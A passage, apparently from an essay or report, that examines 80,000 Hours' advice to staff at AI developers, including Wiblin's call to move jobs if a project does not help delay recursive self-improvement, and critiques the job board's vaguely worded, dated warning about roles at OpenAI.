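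Wiblin said more generally that staff should sometimes quit and speak out. According to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), in October he had urged people at AI developers to reconsider whether their current project was their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement or make it less dangerous, and to "move immediately" if it wasn't. The summary doesn't name a company, and someone could follow the advice by changing teams.

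Of these, the job board's page on OpenAI comes closest to advising against employment at one named developer. It passes the test on roles because it exempts safety and security jobs. It does worse on facts, since the warning mentions only "concerns" and leaves the details to the career review, where most of the evidence about OpenAI dates from 2023 and 2024. It also doesn't say what would end the warning. "Do not recommend almost any roles" could mean either that 80,000 Hours advises against most jobs at OpenAI or merely that it doesn't promote them. 80,000 Hours could fix these problems by choosing one meaning, adding a date and two or three recent facts with OpenAI's reply, and saying what the company would have to do before it would remove the warning.
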